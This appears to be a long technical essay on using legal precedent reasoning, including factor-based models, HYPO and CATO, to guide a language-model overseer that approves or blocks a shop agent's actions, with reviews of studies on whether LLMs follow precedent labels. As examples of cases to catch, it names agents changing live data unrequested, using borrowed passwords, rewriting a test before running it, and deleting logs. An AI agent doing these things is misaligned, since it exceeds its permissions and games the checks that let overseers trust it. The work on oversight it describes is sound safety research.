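The category names become settled here because they have the one factor that Precedent 1 gives as its reason, and the only factor against them is again live data. The product descriptions stay unsettled because nobody has yet decided whether reversibility outranks borrowed credentials.

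Horty proves in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that the reason model is equivalent to a model in which judges narrow earlier rules under Raz's conditions. A judge therefore faces the same limits under either model, but thinking in terms of rankings makes it easier to see what a decision leaves open. Suppose that reviewers have ranked the credentials above a request in one case and above reversibility in another. They still haven't ranked the credentials above the two combined. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, allow a later court to find that two considerations, each too weak alone, are strong enough together.

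### What is a judge free to do in an unsettled case?

When precedents don't settle a case, a judge can choose either outcome, but the precedents still rule out some reasons for the choice. For the product descriptions, they already rule out two of the simplest reasons.

| Decision | Permitted? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, because requested | no | the reviewer of Precedent 2 ranked the credentials above the request |
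| Approve, because reversible | yes | nobody has ranked the credentials against reversibility |
| Block, because of live data | no | the reviewer of Precedent 1 ranked reversibility above live data |
| Block, because of the credentials | yes | nobody has ranked reversibility against the credentials |

The reviewer's choice of reason also affects later cases. If the reviewer approves the new descriptions only because the change is reversible, the overseer must later approve any reversible change that has no factors against it other than live data and borrowed credentials, even if nobody requested it. If the reason is "requested and reversible", the decision does not settle unrequested changes of this kind. As Mullins notes, the more factors a reason contains, the less it constrains later decisions.

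The theory does not specify which permitted outcome to choose. Common law leaves that choice to judges, who have the authority to make it. A language model acting as overseer has no such authority unless someone grants it, so an unsettled case is a natural point for escalation.

### How much depends on the recorded reason?

The verdict on the category names should make the shop's managers uneasy. The agent wants to change live data without being asked, and under the reason model the overseer must allow it, because a reviewer recorded only "reversible" as the reason for an earlier decision. That reviewer may well have taken the user's request for granted. Each way to avoid this result changes how the stored decisions are interpreted.

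One approach is to count a missing factor as a factor for the other side. If "not requested" counts as a factor for blocking, the category names have one that Precedent 1 lacked, so the case becomes unsettled. Prakken shows that counting absences this way can change what the reason model requires, as it does here, but never what the result model requires.

Counting the absence of every factor would be a mistake. In Mullins's example from trade secrets law, bribing the plaintiff's employee weakens a defendant's case, but not bribing anyone doesn't strengthen it. Knowing that a factor is absent is also different from not knowing whether it is present. If the log contains no request, nobody may have made one, or the user may have made it in a meeting. Horty suggests deciding separately for each factor whether its absence should count.

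The overseer could also read Precedent 1 more narrowly, as though the reason had been "requested and reversible". Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation, and courts use it too. For example, under the old English doctrine of common employment, a worker hurt by a colleague could not hold their employer liable. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading earlier decisions as applying only to colleagues engaged in the same activity.

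Horty regards this as overruling a precedent without admitting it, rather than distinguishing it. Mullins argues formally that if judges can add any other favourable factor from the old case to the stated reason, they can keep adding factors until it contains them all. The reason model then collapses into the result model, and what the first court wrote no longer binds anyone. Mullins still defends the reason model, but he would treat restrictive reinterpretation as a limited kind of overruling that needs its own justification. That seems right for overseers too, because a language model can nearly always find some detail of an old case to read into the reason. The people who run the store should decide whether to narrow a precedent.

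The approval of the delivery times still holds despite all of this. Mullins proves that if the result model requires a decision, the reason model still requires it however narrowly later judges reinterpret the reason. An overseer could therefore approve without further checks when even the result model requires approval, and take more care when only the stated reason does. In the second situation, it matters a lot who wrote the reason, because a ranking taken from AgentAuditor's model-written reasoning might be one that no reviewer had in mind.

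### Who assigns the factors?

The discussion so far assumes that someone has already described each case by its factors. In law, producing that description is a large part of the work. Horty and Bench-Capon acknowledge that judges rarely if ever mention factors in this sense, and rarely state the rule behind a decision explicitly. CATO is a program that teaches law students to argue from precedents. Its developers had to consult legal treatises as well as trade secret decisions to find out which considerations mattered.

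The shop has an advantage here because its managers can ask reviewers to tick the factors and write down a reason while they decide. But new actions still arrive without factors attached, so the overseer has to work out whether a command is reversible before it can apply any of the definitions. In the earlier example of the discontinued product, both models would have required approval. Their reasoning was valid, but the description of the case was wrong because nobody yet knew about the cancellation notices.

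The choice of factors also affects which cases precedents settle. If the managers replaced "touches live data" with separate factors for product data and customer data, then Precedent 1, which concerned discount codes, would no longer settle a reversible change to customer records. Both lists could be reasonable. Horty and Bench-Capon warn against drawing conclusions from the number of factors on each side, because the number depends partly on how the analyst divided the facts, and one factor can outweigh several.

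Each factor must also favor the same outcome in every case. "Tested" counts toward approval, but a passing test gives no reassurance if the agent rewrote the test just before running it. If "tested" is the only relevant factor on the list, the theory would still treat this action as having a stronger case for approval than the same action without a test. Horty and Bench-Capon handle such interactions by making the combination its own factor, so the shop would add "tested with a test the agent had changed" to the factors for blocking. The shop can do this only after someone has thought of the combination.

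People will also assign different factors to the same case, which is probably one source of inconsistency in a large store of past decisions. Horty and Bench-Capon cite earlier work that seldom found a single theory to explain every case in a large collection, and they suspect that subjective judgments about factors add to the difficulty. Under Prakken's version of the reason model, an inconsistent store would require both decisions in every new case, so either the store needs repair or the theory needs modifying.

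### Factors that come in degrees

A factor is either present or absent, but many considerations vary in degree. An agent may change forty records or forty thousand, and undoing the change may take a minute or a weekend. Researchers in AI and law call such a quantity a dimension.

A standard example is the tax question of whether someone who moved abroad for a while has changed their fiscal domicile. Suppose a court decided that a taxpayer had, after 30 months abroad with 60% of income earned there. The next taxpayer spent 24 months abroad and earned 75% there. Under the result model, the precedent settles the new case only if the new case is at least as favourable to the same outcome on every dimension. The second taxpayer's stay was shorter, so the precedent does not settle the case.

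Suppose the first court had also explained that 12 months abroad was enough. Most people would think this settles the new case, since 24 months is twice the stated minimum and the share of foreign income is higher than in the first case. Horty's first extension of the reason model to dimensions didn't give that answer. He reports in *Modifying the reason model* that the extended model unexpectedly turned out to be equivalent to the result model, so stating a lower threshold had no effect. He later revised the model to prevent this.

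The philosopher Adam Rigoni gives each dimension a switching point, and values on either side of it favour different outcomes. In Prakken's illustration, a stay of 18 months or more favours a change of domicile, one of six months or less counts against it, and anything in between favours neither. Once the values are classified this way, the judge can treat the dimension much like an ordinary factor.

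Prakken objects that people often can't say which side a given value favours. He defines a version in which they only have to say which direction helps which side, for example that a longer stay always helps the case for a change. The judge's reason is a set of thresholds, one for every dimension, and a later case that meets all of them must have the same outcome. Thresholds of 12 months and 60% settle the new taxpayer's case. The drawback is that the judge must set a threshold even for a dimension that seems irrelevant.

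This seems worthwhile for the shop. The managers would struggle to say how many records a change must affect before its size counts in favor of blocking it, but they would all agree that a larger change is more worrying. A reviewer could approve the discount codes with the reason "up to 500 records, reversible within an hour", which gives the overseer more information than "reversible" alone. It also prevents someone from using the approval of a small change as a precedent for an enormous one.

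### A ranking built piece by piece

In his book-length account of precedent, Horty (2025) describes how the decisions of many courts together build a group ranking of reasons. He had already argued in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that this account fits courts better than the usual picture, in which they make rules and then modify them. Each court adds only the part of the ranking that its own case requires, with the details of a real dispute in front of it.

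The shop's store grew in the same way, and whoever decides on the product descriptions will fill in one more piece.

However, the order in which cases arrive matters. Suppose one reviewer would block the new descriptions because of the password and another would approve them because the change is reversible. Both decisions are consistent with the past ones, so the shop's policy depends on who is on duty when the case arrives. The other reviewer must then follow a ranking of the two reasons that they disagree with. Courts accept this partly because higher courts can overrule a bad decision. An overseer's store of precedents would need a similar way to reopen a question.

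Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed in 2022 that people could give machines norms by the same procedure. By 2023 the collaboration also included Eric Pacuit, and Canavotto summarised the research in a seminar report, *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023). She describes it as a hybrid way to acquire and represent normative knowledge, based on the reason model, and suggests a robot childminder as a possible application.

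Suppose a mother lets her child stay in the garden on a cold evening because a friend is visiting. The robot must allow the same on the next cold evening when a friend is there. If the child also has a fever, the precedent no longer settles the matter, and the robot should ask. The father calls the child in because of the fever, and his decision adds to the ranking of reasons that the mother's decision began. The parents have taught the robot something about how they weigh friendship, cold and illness without writing any rules, and it can explain its next decision by citing theirs.

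The proposal is appealing because the alternatives have weaknesses. WWTF's *Information and Communication Technology Call 2023* describes AXAIS, a later project on the same problem, co-led by Horty. According to the project's description, encoding norms by hand can be impractical, while machine learning leaves people unsure what the system has learned and makes its decisions harder to justify. Precedents with recorded reasons partly avoid both problems, since people decide only the cases that arise and anyone can inspect the resulting ranking.

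But the robot still has to recognise a fever, and someone must already have put fever on the list of factors. In 2022 that was a serious obstacle to using the proposal outside a small, carefully described domain. AXAIS plans to combine large language models with logic and legal reasoning, and current models can probably do much of the work of turning a description into factors. If the model has described the new case correctly, the formal test can then establish whether the precedents require a decision.

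## How does an overseer tell a relevant difference from an irrelevant one?

A retrieval program that compares embeddings finds cases that read alike, but these may still differ in the one fact that matters, like the shop's two deletion commands with different passwords. Cases that read differently can also share the fact that matters, as do two short passages in Zhang and Ashley (2026), *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*. In one, a biotech company keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. In the other, a complaint about copied textile pricing, the plaintiff never limited which employees could view the process. The passages have few words in common, but in both, the company took no security measures, which counts against it in a trade secrets dispute.

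*LawLLM* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell relevant precedents from cases with similar text, using American court cases. Each model received a case and ten candidates, of which one was a precedent the judges had considered and the other nine merely had similar text. GPT-4 picked the real precedent 26.2% of the time, and a smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task did so 31.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. These are old models, and the test was somewhat unfair to them, because some of the nine may have been good precedents that no judge used.

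### Similar in what respect?

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in his 1972 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that calling two things similar means very little until someone specifies in what respect. He pointed out that if sharing one property were enough to make two things similar, everything would be similar to everything else, and if they had to share every property, no two things would be similar.

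Counting shared properties doesn't help either. Goodman treats a property as a class of things, so every possible grouping counts as a property. In a world of *n* things, any two of them share 2ⁿ⁻² classes. With three things, each pair shares two properties, membership in that pair and membership in the whole trio. Every pair is therefore equally similar by this count.

Goodman argues that a property's importance depends on who is comparing and why. This is his answer to an objection most people would raise, that such groupings are not real properties and that only important ones should count. At an airport, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about their destination and owner. Once someone has named the property that two bags share, calling them similar adds no information.

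This doesn't make similarity useless. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a definition that includes the missing choices:

*s*(*a*, *b*) = *θf*(*A* ∩ *B*) − *αf*(*A* ∖ *B*) − *βf*(*B* ∖ *A*)

Here *A* and *B* are the sets of features of the two things, and *f* gives the weight of a set of features. The three Greek letters set how much shared features add to the similarity and how much features that only one thing has subtract from it. Once someone has fixed the features and weights, similarity has a definite value. The shop's managers would give a borrowed password a very large weight. An embedding model's weights are implicit and come from training on general text, so nobody at the shop chose them.

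### A difference needs a reason

Any two cases also differ in countless ways, so a lawyer who wants to distinguish a precedent has to explain why a difference matters. Ashley (1987), in *Distinguishing*, gives the example of a twelve-year-old boy who asks why his fifteen-year-old sister may see a film and he may not. His parents answer that she is three years older, but they still need to say why age matters, perhaps because the film ends after his bedtime or is rated for teenagers. Pointing out that his sister is a girl or has more money would not help them. Her extra homework is a relevant difference, but it is a reason to keep her at home instead.

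The boy can dispute the reason as well as the difference. He can argue that he is practically a teenager because he turns thirteen next month, and point out that his friend Noah, who is also twelve, was allowed to go.

A computer program could search for such reasons indefinitely. Ashley limits the search by taking them from past decisions, assuming that the features that mattered before are the ones that matter now. He and Edwina Rissland built HYPO this way for disputes over trade secrets. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes its library of dimensions, each of which captures one way of arguing such a case. A dimension specifies when it applies, which fact affects the strength of a case, and in which direction. One dimension, for example, is the number of outsiders the plaintiff told about the secret. Telling more outsiders weakens the plaintiff's case.

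Given a new case, HYPO finds the dimensions that apply or nearly apply, and arranges the past cases by which of these they share with it. A past case that shares more of them is more "on point". HYPO then builds an argument in three moves. In one example, the plaintiff had revealed its secret to a handful of outsiders:

1. For the defendant, HYPO cites *Midland-Ross*, which the plaintiff lost after telling outsiders.
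2. For the plaintiff, it responds that the secret in *Midland-Ross* had reached 100 outsiders, many more than in the new case. It also cites *Data General*, in which the plaintiff won despite telling 6,000.
3. For the defendant, it replies that the outsiders in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secret.

A promise of secrecy explained the result in *Data General*, although the number of outsiders had looked decisive until the last move. HYPO can also change the facts to test an argument. If the outsiders in the new case had promised secrecy too, *Data General* would become the closest precedent and the plaintiff's position would be much stronger. An overseer could use this technique to find which missing fact would affect its decision, and then ask the user about it.

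### Emphasising a difference or playing it down

HYPO can list relevant differences, but some of them are easy to answer. *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain* (Aleven and Ashley, 1995) presents CATO, a tutoring system that adds a hierarchy above the factors. Factors support or weaken more general concerns, which in turn bear on the legal issues. For example, a nondisclosure agreement and security measures are different factors, but both are evidence that the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret. *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (Ashley and Aleven, 1997) describes how CATO uses this hierarchy to emphasise or downplay a difference.

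Prakken (2025), in *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications*, distinguishes two ways to downplay a difference, substitution and cancellation. A company predicts that John will remain a customer because he resembles Maria, who stayed. Maria had downloaded the company's software and John has not, but he has downloaded a brochure, which can substitute for the software download because it also indicates interest in the company's products. John didn't reply to the last mailing, which counts against the prediction, but this is cancelled by his contact with the help desk, which shows he is still in touch with the company.

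*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) gives exact definitions for this approach. A distinction is a factor that only one of the two cases has and that makes the precedent a worse guide to the new case. Either it appears only in the precedent and favoured the side that won, or it appears only in the new case and favours the side that lost the precedent.

Each link in the hierarchy is strong or weak. If a factor has only a weak connection to a concern, an opposing factor in the same case with a strong connection blocks its support. Support that nothing blocks is called effective. With "the other case" meaning the one that lacks the distinguishing factor, the definitions are:

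- An arguer can emphasise a distinction if it effectively supports some concern for which the other case has no effective support on the same side.
- An arguer can downplay a distinction if it effectively supports some concern for which the other case has effective support from a different factor on the same side.
- A distinction is significant if an arguer can emphasise it and nobody can downplay it.

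Suppose the shop's managers sort their factors under two concerns. "Requested" and "other credentials" bear on whether the agent has permission. "Reversible", "tested" and "live data" bear on whether people could contain any damage. Each factor is strongly linked to its concern. The reviewer has approved the new delivery times, so that decision is now a precedent too. The user then asks for new product photos, a reversible change that the agent has not tested.

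| New action | Precedent | Distinction | Concern | Same-side support in the other case | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product photos | delivery times (approved) | no longer tested | damage | reversible | no |
| Category names | discount codes (approved) | not requested | permission | none | yes |
| Product descriptions | discount codes (approved) | other credentials | permission | none | yes |

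The missing test matters little for the photos, because another command can still undo the change. For the category names, no remaining factor shows that the agent has permission, which is why the managers are uneasy that the reason model requires them to approve that change. An overseer could reasonably escalate a case like this, where a precedent formally requires approval but a significant distinction remains.

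The product descriptions show a gap in Zhang and colleagues' definitions. Someone could argue that the user's request makes up for the borrowed password, since both bear on permission. The definitions don't include this kind of reply, called cancellation. It would fail in the shop anyway, because the reviewer of Precedent 2 ranked the credentials above a request, but it might succeed in another store.

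A hierarchy can also connect cases that have no factors in common. *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (Canavotto and Horty, 2023) describes two parents deciding who gets ice cream. Emma folded her clothes but was inattentive in class, and one parent allows the ice cream because behaving well at home outweighs misbehaving at school. Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, then asks the other parent. Nothing he did matches anything Emma did, but at the higher level both children behaved well at home and misbehaved at school, so he should get ice cream too. If the store recorded only that folding clothes outweighed inattention, Emma's case would have no bearing on his.

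The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon objects that researchers invented these middle levels to describe what judges do, and that the levels have no legal force. Canavotto and Horty accept that this may be true of trade secrets law, but they are interested in reasoning about norms in general. The objection is weaker for an overseer, because the shop's managers have the authority to decide which concerns matter and how the factors relate to them.

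### Can language models find significant distinctions?

Zhang and colleagues tested six models on three tasks, using 253 pairs of cases for each task. The models had to list all the distinctions between two cases, judge whether an arguer could emphasise or downplay a given distinction, and find every significant distinction. One program generated the cases by picking four factors for each from CATO's list, and another computed the correct answers. The models received only lists of factors, not stories. For the two harder tasks, the prompt also contained the hierarchy, the definitions, a procedure to follow and a worked example.

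| Model | Listing distinctions | Role of one distinction | Finding all significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 100% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

The scores in the last column are very low partly because an answer counted only if it contained exactly the right set of distinctions. A model that found three of four scored the same as one that found none. With reasoning, Qwen judged each distinction correctly 78.7% of the time. If a pair of cases has four distinctions and errors are independent, a model with that accuracy would get all four right about 38% of the time, close to Qwen's score of 34%.

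Strict scoring can't explain GPT-5's result as easily. Two cases with four factors each have at most eight distinctions, and a model that is right 92.1% of the time would get all eight right in about half the pairs. GPT-5 got every distinction right in less than a quarter. Either the distinctions in the last task were harder, or the model made more mistakes when it had to work through several at once.

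In one recorded error, for example, gpt-oss-120b classified the fact that two products were identical as a significant distinction because it found nothing else in the precedent to support the same legal issue. It missed a path in the hierarchy linking that issue to another factor in the precedent, the defendant's use of invasive techniques to get the information.

Zhang and colleagues also report that models consistently use more computation on wrong answers than on right ones. In the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 reasoning tokens (word fragments) on wrong answers and 3,081 on right ones. In their own figures, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers in both harder tasks. The pattern doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors, because difficult questions tend to take longer and produce more mistakes. Qwen also did far better with reasoning than without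 it.

All six models date from 2025, and there seems to be no published retest with newer ones. Models have since become much better at long, exact reasoning, so current ones would probably score higher. The cases were also artificial, with randomly chosen factors that can form combinations no court would see, so a model can't check its answer against what it has learned about real disputes. On the other hand, the models were given the factors, which they would have to find themselves in a real case.

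An overseer should leave this step to an ordinary program. Such a program computed every correct answer in this experiment, so once someone has built the hierarchy, a language model doesn't need to trace paths through it.

### Do factors improve the choice of precedent?

Comparing cases by factors does not necessarily give better decisions than measuring distance. Prakken reports a test by a student, Joep Nouwens, for the Dutch driving licence office, which decides who is medically fit to drive. Nouwens had data on 15,843 past cases, described by 123 dimensions such as eyesight and epileptic attacks. He used 80% of the cases as precedents and the rest as test cases.

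| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copy the decision in the most similar case | 92% |
| Follow the precedents where they settle the case, otherwise copy the most similar case | 91% |
| Follow the precedents where they settle the case, otherwise answer "fit" | 70% |
| Follow the precedents where they settle the case, otherwise answer "unfit" | 64% |

The two lowest scores, 70% and 64%, indicate that the precedents settled few cases. When they did not settle a case, exactly one of the fixed answers, "fit" or "unfit", was right. So if the precedents were always right about the cases they did settle, they settled only about a third of them all. With 123 dimensions, a new driver will nearly always be worse than an earlier one in some respect and better in another.

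Plain similarity did very well here, but the cases were compared on medical facts recorded for this kind of decision, and choosing those facts had already excluded most irrelevant details. An embedding of raw text has no such filter, so the result supports describing cases by relevant features more than retrieving them by embeddings. AgentAuditor's notes on scenario, risk and behaviour are a loose version of such features, though they improved its accuracy only slightly. Prakken warns that accurate predictions show legally correct reasoning only if the system uses the same knowledge as people do and reasons with it in the same way.

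### Learning which features matter

If nobody has written a list of factors, a program can try to learn one from past decisions. Paulino-Passos and Toni do this in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) with a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests such as "aged 21 or under". Training picks the tests that best separate the outcomes. The researchers then describe each case by the tests it passes, and a past case is relevant to a new one only if the new case passes every test the past case passed.

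When relevant cases disagree, more specific ones override more general ones. Suppose the default is to approve. A past case with the single feature "other credentials" was blocked, which overrides the default. Another, with both "other credentials" and "emergency", was approved, which overrides the first case. The overseer blocks a new action with "other credentials" but no "emergency", because the emergency case is not relevant to it.

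On 2,000 simulated decisions about a welfare benefit, this method was right 99.5% of the time and ordinary decision trees 99.6%. On COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 American defendants, it was right 66.3% of the time and the trees 67.5%. But the COMPAS task was to predict who would reoffend, and that outcome was not a decision anyone could have based on precedent. The welfare decisions are closer to an overseer's task, but they were simulated.

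People can inspect this method more easily. On COMPAS, the resulting network of cases was on average about 91% smaller than the decision tree. But cases that differed in the original data can become identical when only the learned tests describe them, and some of these identical cases have opposite outcomes. Giving each such group its majority outcome produced the best results. In the shop, that could erase the one decision in which a reviewer had noticed something unusual. Training also picks up only differences that affected past outcomes, so it won't produce a factor for behaviour nobody has seen.

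### Finding the factors in text

Zhang and Ashley's study of trade-secret passages offers some evidence that language models can extract factors reliably. One language model wrote passages of two to four sentences, each meant to express one of CATO's 26 factors or none. A second model labelled them, and a third resolved disagreements. People then checked a random sample of 220 passages without seeing the labels and agreed with the models on 217 (98.6%).

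That high accuracy was on easy material. The researchers had already discarded passages in which the models could not confirm the intended factor, and most of the rest contained a single factor, stated briefly. A real case file has several factors, disputed facts, and evidence scattered over many pages. An agent's session log is probably more like a case file than like these passages.

The main experiment examined the internal states of three small open models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, as they processed the passages. For every factor, a simple classifier could use a model's internal state to separate passages with the factor from passages without it, with an AUC of at least 0.998. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random passage with the factor above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a classifier that only counted words and pairs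 of words did nearly as well, so these results can't show whether the internal states represent the legal point or just the vocabulary that usually goes with it.

Some of the factors are similar enough to be confused. One applies if a competitor could have learned the secret by taking the product apart, and another applies if the competitor actually did so. Zhang and Ashley looked for the single internal feature that best predicted each factor, and in the smallest model it was the same feature for both. An overseer that confused these two factors would be making the same kind of mistake as one that treated "the agent could have used the backup password" as "the agent used it".

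Zhang and Ashley suggest a harder test, using pairs of passages with the same wording but different legal facts, such as security measures taken by someone other than the plaintiff. The shop's managers could build a similar test from their own logs. They would take a command that the agent ran with its own password, change only the password, and check whether the overseer assigns the same factors to both versions.

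## Do language models actually follow the precedents they are shown?

The shop's managers can test an overseer by changing its precedents as well as the new action. If they reverse the labels on the precedents and the verdict stays the same, the overseer isn't following those labels, even if its verdicts are accurate.

Yao, Chen and colleagues ran this test on seven current models in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. Their cases were customers' requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims. None involved the behaviour of an AI system, so the results apply to overseers of agents only by analogy. The set-up is close to an overseer's, though, since a model reads some written rules, a new case and three similar past cases, then approves or denies the request.

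### The hot-water request

In one request, a guest renting an apartment for five nights reports on the first day, with a video, that the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The host replies that the tank is small and refills in an hour. Airbnb's policy, as the researchers paraphrased it, covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences, so it could support either decision. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided the request six times without precedents and approved it three times.

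The researchers then wrote near-copies of the request to serve as precedents. The policy clearly rules out a refund in three of them: the shower head sprays slightly to one side, the guests emptied the tank by leaving the tap on for an hour, and the guest complains three weeks after checkout without evidence. It clearly requires a refund in three others: the host cancelled the day before, there was no hot water all stay in winter, and there was no running water at all.

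| Precedents shown | Label on them | Approvals out of six |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3 |
| Clear denials | deny | 0 |
| Clear denials | approve | 6 |
| Clear denials | none | 6 |
| Clear approvals | none | 0 |

Changing the labels on the clear denials reversed the decision. In the last two rows, the precedents had no labels and, oddly, pushed the model away from the outcome that their facts supported. DeepSeek treated the short supply of hot water as an amenity that did not function when it was shown alongside a crooked shower head, but called it a minor inconvenience when it was shown alongside an apartment with no water.

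### Measuring the two effects

Yao and colleagues wrote 310 requests under nine policies, from organisations including Steam, Apple and the US tax authority. They kept the 65 that DeepSeek approved in one, two or three of four attempts. Let *A*₊ be the approval rate when the precedents' facts call for approval, and *A*₋ the rate when those facts call for denial. The label effect *L* and the facts contrast *F* are then:

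*L* = ½ [*A*₊(approve) − *A*₊(deny) + *A*₋(approve) − *A*₋(deny)]

*F* = *A*₊(no label) − *A*₋(no label)

The word in brackets is the label on all three precedents. A positive *L* means that the model moves towards the labels, and a negative *F* means that it moves away from what the facts of the precedents call for. DeepSeek's approval rates were:

| Facts of the three precedents | Labelled "approve" | No label | Labelled "deny" |
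|---|---|---|---|
| Call for approval | 40.0% | 34.6% | 6.4% |
| Call for denial | 76.7% | 58.5% | 32.1% |

Switching the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 33.6 points in the first row and 44.6 in the second, so *L*, the average of the two, is 39.1 points. *F* is about −24 points.

In a well-kept store, the labels match the facts, so only the top-left and bottom-right combinations should occur. Their approval rates, 40.0% and 32.1%, are only eight percentage points apart because the labels and the facts have opposite effects that largely cancel out. DeepSeek approved 51.5% of requests without precedents, so even three correctly approved near-copies made approval less likely.

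The result model from legal theory partly explains this. If a reviewer has granted a refund for a crooked shower head, a guest with too little hot water has a stronger claim and must get one too. If a reviewer has refused a refund to a guest who had no water at all, the guest with too little hot water must also be refused. Both past decisions are wrong under the policy, but a judge bound by precedent would have to follow them, and these two combinations produced the highest and lowest approval rates. Correctly labelled precedents leave this guest's request unsettled, because it is weaker than the approved cases and stronger than the denied ones.

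DeepSeek may have reasoned roughly this way, but the same pattern would appear if the label effect and the facts contrast were additive. Either way, the model's instructions were to apply the written criteria, so following a wrong label was a mistake in this task.

### When labels matter less

The label effect was positive under all nine policies. It rose to 51.9 points when the near-copies differed from the request only on the rule that made it a close call. It also appeared on requests where DeepSeek was not truly undecided. In 34 further attempts without precedents, 41 of the 65 requests proved less evenly balanced than they had first seemed, yet the label effect on those 41 was 41.5 points. On six invented policies, letting the model reason in writing before answering reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

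Warnings reduced the label effect but did not eliminate it. In a separate run, the effect was 39.0 points without a warning and 21.8 when the researchers added that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide. Telling the model outright not to rely on recorded decisions lowered it only to 29.1. The margins of error for the two warnings overlap, so the milder wording may not be better.

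Precedent labels affected DeepSeek's decisions much more when the precedents closely resembled the request. The label effect was 39.6 points with near-copies of the request itself. With near-copies of another, randomly chosen request under the same policy, it was 6.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This is reasonable, since a distant precedent should carry less weight. But the facts contrast was still −16.7 points with the other request's precedents, so those cases influenced the decision even though their labels hardly counted.

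In a working system a retrieval program picks the precedents, so the researchers also put all 780 near-copies into a store and used a keyword search to find the three best matches for each request under the same policy. For 61 of the 65 requests, all three were near-copies of that request. Reversing every label in the store moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 24.9 points towards the reversed labels. When the researchers left out each request's near-copies, the shift was 15.6 points. The smaller figure is probably more realistic, because few real stores hold three near-copies of every new case. Even that shift is large enough that the people who run a store need a way to find and correct wrong labels.

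### Larger models ignored the labels but not the facts

The researchers repeated the main experiment with three Claude models from Anthropic and three GPT models from OpenAI, listed from smallest to largest within each family. "Same rule" refers to the near-copies that differ only on the disputed rule, and "n.s." marks results indistinguishable from zero.

| Model | Label effect | Label effect, same rule | Facts contrast | Facts contrast, same rule |
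|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1 (n.s.) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (n.s.) | −3.6 (n.s.) | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (n.s.) | +2.3 (n.s.) | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (n.s.) | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

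Four of the seven models followed the labels, but Opus, Terra and Sol did not, and Sol moved slightly away from them in the same-rule test. An average change near zero can include changes in both directions. In the same-rule test, "approve" labels raised Opus's approval rate on 11 requests and lowered it on 20.

If written rules have the final say, as they did here, a model should ignore a wrong label. But if the managers have expressed what they want only through past decisions, an overseer that ignores the labels is disregarding what the managers want. The experiment can't show whether Opus or Sol would follow precedents they were told were binding, because neither model was told that.

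The facts contrast was negative in all six Claude and GPT models, with both kinds of near-copy. Yao and colleagues offer two explanations:

- **Discriminative inference:** the model compares the request with cases that deserve approval and notices what the request lacks, whether or not the rules make that decisive.
- **Contrast bias:** strong cases raise the bar, so an ordinary request looks weak beside them.

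To look for a difference, the researchers used the judgments of three people who had decided 40 of the requests using only the written policy. DeepSeek's facts contrast was −24.6 points on requests these people would approve and −25.0 on those they would deny, which favours neither explanation. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), an older experiment on search results, found something similar to contrast bias. Models usually gave documents lower relevance scores after a run of highly relevant ones, although one model did the reverse in one setting.

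The precedents also made the strongest models agree less with the human judges. Without precedents, Sol agreed with the judges in 94.9% of decisions. When the keyword search added correctly labelled precedents, Sol's agreement fell by 15.4 points and Opus's by 19.7. The 40 cases were close calls, and the judges thought that the policy did not directly decide 35 of them, so disagreeing with the judges is not always an error. Still, the drop matters because developers add precedents to bring a model closer to human judgment.

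The facts contrast could be dangerous in an overseer of agents. Suppose the shop's store of precedents contains several cases in which an agent wiped the customer database and deleted the logs, all correctly labelled "block". Another agent now proposes to borrow a password for a small, reversible edit. An overseer that disregards labels but is sensitive to contrast might judge this edit harmless by comparison. Nobody seems to have tested this with agents' actions, but a store built from memorable incidents would make the problem more likely. Hiding the labels to stop a model copying them would not solve it, because the contrast appeared with unlabelled cases.

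### Flipped labels in older experiments

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) recounts the main results on wrong labels in prompts. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that giving the examples random labels barely reduced accuracy, which suggested that models learned the format from the examples and took the answer from elsewhere. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that very large models could learn to follow consistently reversed labels, but smaller ones could not.

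Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with one to twelve billion parameters. Across eight classification tasks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 69.5% without examples, 79.3% with eight correct examples and 52.8% with eight examples with reversed labels. When sorting positive from negative reviews, it followed the reversed labels only about half the time. The wrong labels disrupted the model's classifications but did not teach it a new standard.

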